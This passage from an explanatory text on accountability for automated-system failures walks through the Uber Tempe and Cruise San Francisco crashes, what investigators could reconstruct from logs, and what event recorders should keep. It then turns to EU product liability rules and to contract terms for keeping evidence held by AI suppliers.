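| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | Held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | Sounded an alarm and planned to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | – | – | The operator took the wheel, at 39 mph |

The software detected Herzberg in plenty of time but never classified her as a pedestrian. Whenever the classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was steadily crossing the road. Uber had also not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

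The braking delay was a design choice too. Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason, so the software waited a second before any emergency braking, without alerting the operator. It also could not brake harder than 7 metres per second squared. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was travelling at 19.3 metres per second and, judging by its logged speeds, was about 22 metres from her. The steady deceleration it needed to stop in that distance was

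*v*²/2*d* = 19.3² / (2 × 22) ≈ 8.5 metres per second squared

The police found that the car could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road. Avoiding the collision required 8.5 m/s², which was above Uber's limit, so the software treated the collision as unavoidable. Uber had designed it not to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. Because brakes take a moment to reach full force, the car might still have hit the pedestrian if it had started an emergency stop immediately, but probably at a much lower speed.

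Investigators could establish all this because Uber gave them the data and, at their request, a playback of the sensor recordings. They checked the car's movements against separate recordings from Volvo's equipment. A camera inside the car showed the operator looking down 23 times in about the last three minutes. She told investigators she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet had recorded no input from her, and records from her phone showed it had been streaming a video throughout the trip. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

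The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also found that Uber had contributed by assessing risks poorly, supervising operators weakly and failing to guard against complacency, which is common when people monitor a machine that seldom fails. Supervisors rarely watched video from the cameras inside the cars. Uber also switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. In Volvo's simulations, that braking system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movements.

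None of these findings established who was legally responsible. The NTSB does not assign blame, and American law bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil claims for damages. Local prosecutors had previously worked with Uber, so they passed the case to Sheila Polk, the chief prosecutor of another Arizona county. In March 2019, eight months before the NTSB adopted its report, Polk wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, without giving reasons (Polk, 2019).

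Prosecutors first charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and the Maricopa County Superior Court sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (*Sentencing Order*, 2023).

This outcome only partly fits Elish's account. Vasquez was neglecting her one job, so she deserved some of the blame. But Uber relied mainly on one person's attention to protect against its software's known limitations, and it could have used its cameras to discover that she was not paying attention. The explanation of the crash supports criticism of both Vasquez and Uber, but only Vasquez was prosecuted.

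Uber used the explanation to revise its testing program without needing a verdict. By the time it resumed testing in December 2018, it had changed the software to keep an object's movement history after reclassifying it and to account for people crossing outside crosswalks. It had also put two operators in each car. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision.

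### Cruise's collision in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The Cruise car braked but ran over her. It stopped, then moved off again and dragged her under it for about 20 feet. She survived.

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that Exponent found the car had correctly detected and tracked the pedestrian before the impact. Afterwards the software misclassified the collision as a side impact and made the car pull over instead of staying where it was. According to Carrier Management (2024), this happened because the car failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of it had hit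 her, and was wrong about its own position. Cruise issued a recall on 7 November 2023 for a defect in the software that responds to collisions, according to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator.

The data showed fairly clearly what had gone wrong, but Cruise's account to the authorities left out the worst part, the dragging. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated what the company had told regulators, and Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with California's utilities commission. The report found that more than 100 employees had learned about the dragging before the company briefed officials on 3 October. In the briefings, staff did not mention the dragging aloud because they intended to play a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself". Internet problems probably prevented some officials from seeing the whole video clearly. Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with correcting news reports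 that wrongly blamed their car for the first collision.

Companies must also report such crashes, and what happened afterwards, to NHTSA in writing. NHTSA's *Consent Order*, a settlement with Cruise, records that the reports due after one day and ten days both omitted the dragging. Cruise first described it in a report on 3 November, after California had suspended its permit for driverless cars.

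But Cruise had given NHTSA the full video on 3 October, before the first written report, even though Cruise's account of the event was incomplete. A video may be enough for an investigator who knows what to look for, but regulators who receive many crash reports also rely on the company to point out what matters.

Cruise paid NHTSA a civil penalty of $1.5 million. In a separate criminal case, it admitted providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation. In *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the U.S. Attorney's Office announced a $500,000 fine and an agreement to defer prosecution while Cruise met certain conditions for three years. The car had no operator in it to blame, and prosecutors charged the company. Both penalties were for what the company reported, not for injuring the woman.

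Quinn Emanuel's report has limits as evidence. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) pointed out that the firm's clients were Cruise and GM, and that the report does not cover GM's internal discussions. The firm also did not interview the regulators. In its own summary, Cruise emphasised the finding that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators in the briefings. The later criminal case concerned Cruise's written report to regulators, so it does not strictly contradict that finding. Even so, investigators should not rely only on a company's explanation of its own failure, or on one it has paid for.

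### What a recorder has to keep

The Uber crash could be explained because the car was a test vehicle that recorded far more than an ordinary car does. In 2017 Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot should carry an "ethical black box", and the 2022 recorder format for social robots is based on that idea.

UN Regulation 157 already requires a simpler recorder in cars with automated lane keeping, which drives the car on certain roads while the driver does something else. The recorder logs when the system switches on or off, when it asks the driver to take over, when the driver overrides it, and when it begins an emergency manoeuvre or detects a collision. Each entry has a time and, where relevant, a reason, such as a system failure that prompted a takeover request. These entries mainly help establish whether the driver or the system was in control.

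| | Events | High-level decisions | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed in Tempe | Speed, braking and the operator's gaze | Each classification, predicted path and response | Why the software lost track of her path, and why Uber delayed braking |
| Needed in San Francisco | Both impacts, the first stop and the dragging | Classifying a side impact and pulling over | Why the software misjudged the collision |
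| UN Regulation 157 recorder | Changes of control, emergency manoeuvres and collisions | Little beyond the start of certain manoeuvres | Brief reasons for some events, such as a system failure |
| Ethical black box, in the 2022 format | Sensor readings and motor commands | A code for each decision, if the maker includes it | A reason for each decision, if the maker includes it |

If the car in Tempe had carried only the lane-keeping recorder, investigators would have learned that the software was driving, that the operator took the wheel at the last moment and that the car crashed. They would have had no record of the software's changing classifications. The recorder's times need only be accurate to within a second, so it might not have shown how late the operator reacted. With so little information about the software, investigators could easily have concluded that the operator alone was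 at fault.

Uber's much fuller log also left out some reasons. It showed that the software kept changing its prediction, but investigators needed an account of the software's design to understand why. Uber told them it had added a braking delay because of false alarms. A recorder can store the reasons for a machine's decisions, as IEEE 7001 requires at the fourth of its levels for investigators, but the reasons for a company's decisions have to come from its design records and staff.

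### Liability when the explanation is missing

An injured person may never get logs like Uber's. According to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*, EU rules have made producers pay for damage caused by defective products since 1985, whether or not they were careless, and the EU updated these rules in 2024. The new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, so the old rules still cover a delivery robot sold the year before.

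The injured person must normally prove that the product was defective, which is difficult when only the maker has the data. Article 9 of the new directive lets someone with a plausible claim ask a court to make the company disclose relevant evidence. The court must keep the disclosure proportionate and protect trade secrets, and it can require the company to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand.

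Under Article 10, the court presumes that the product was defective if the company fails to disclose the evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage. Even if the company discloses everything, the court must presume a defect, a causal link or both if the case is so technical that proving them would be excessively difficult and the injured person shows that they are likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

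Suppose a delivery robot breaks a pedestrian's ankle. If the maker refuses a court order to hand over the robot's log, the court presumes that the robot was defective. If the maker hands over millions of network values that no expert can interpret, the pedestrian might show that a defect was likely by finding similar collisions involving the same software. The maker would then need a convincing explanation to rebut the presumption of a defect. The directive therefore gives companies a financial reason to be able to explain their products, although it does not create a general right to an explanation.

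The outcome is less clear if the maker never recorded the robot's decisions. Article 9 covers only evidence that the maker has, so the maker could argue that it withheld nothing. The rule for cases that are too hard to prove may still help the pedestrian, but courts will have to decide how broadly it applies. Requiring a recorder would address this problem more directly.

The directive also eases the problem of many hands for the injured person. If the robot's maker and the supplier of its vision software are both liable, the pedestrian can recover the full amount from either, and the two companies can settle their shares between themselves afterwards.

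EU countries must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Hesse, 2026) reports that Germany's new law applies from that date. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Austria consulted on a draft until 12 November but still had no government bill before parliament on 4 December. Until Austria passes a law, someone injured there generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company, though Austrian courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as possible.

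ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that, under the directive, a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for injuries to people but not for money the agent loses. An applicant wrongly refused a loan therefore has no claim under the directive. Patients hurt in the hospital flood might have one, but the hospital could not use the directive to recover the cost of its ruined equipment, because property used only for professional purposes is excluded.

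The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make it easier to prove claims based on fault, but later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the gaps this left with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that lawmakers disagreed in October 2026 about bringing such rules back.

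### When another company has the evidence

Uber and Cruise developed their own driving software and held most of the relevant data, but many organisations buy AI from suppliers who rely on other suppliers. Ana Jankov and Piernot pointed out in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (November 2026) that the organisation with the duty to explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. Its logs may contain an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, the documents it retrieved or the settings that shaped the result. The supplier may also have since replaced the model, so rerunning the case may give a different answer.

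The water utility would have this problem if it rented its pipe model from a software company that ran it on its own servers. After the hospital flood, the utility might have only the list of rankings. Its engineers could not show whether the cause was the soil map, a change to the model or a threshold the supplier had adjusted without telling them. Before it signs the contract, the utility needs to settle who will keep the evidence needed to identify the cause of a failure.

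| Evidence | Who probably has it | What the utility should arrange |
|---|---|---|
| The pipe records used for each ranking | The utility, which may since have corrected them | Save a dated copy with every ranking |
| The model version and its settings | The supplier | Log both with every ranking, and require the supplier to keep old versions in working order |
| Changes to the model | The supplier | Require notice before each change, with test results on the utility's own pipes |
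| Changes that engineers made to the list | The utility | Record who made each change and why |
| Data and software from the supplier's own suppliers | Companies the utility has no contract with | Require the supplier to obtain the same terms from them |

The contract should also require the supplier to preserve everything relevant as soon as the utility reports a serious failure, and to hand it over within a fixed number of days. If the supplier wants to protect trade secrets, an independent expert could examine the model under a duty of confidentiality. These terms must remain in force after the contract ends, because the Product Liability Directive generally allows claims for up to ten years after a product goes on the market, and longer for some injuries that take time to appear.

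The utility should test these arrangements the same way the city would test the robot's log. It could pick a ranking from two years ago and ask the supplier to reproduce it and explain why one main ranked where it did. A supplier that can't do this while the main is intact is unlikely to do so after a flood.

A small utility may not be able to get such terms from a large supplier. It could negotiate jointly with other utilities, or choose a simpler model that it can run and store itself. If it signs without them, its managers accept the risk that they won't be able to explain a failure. They should answer for that decision even if nobody ever finds out why the model ranked the main so low.
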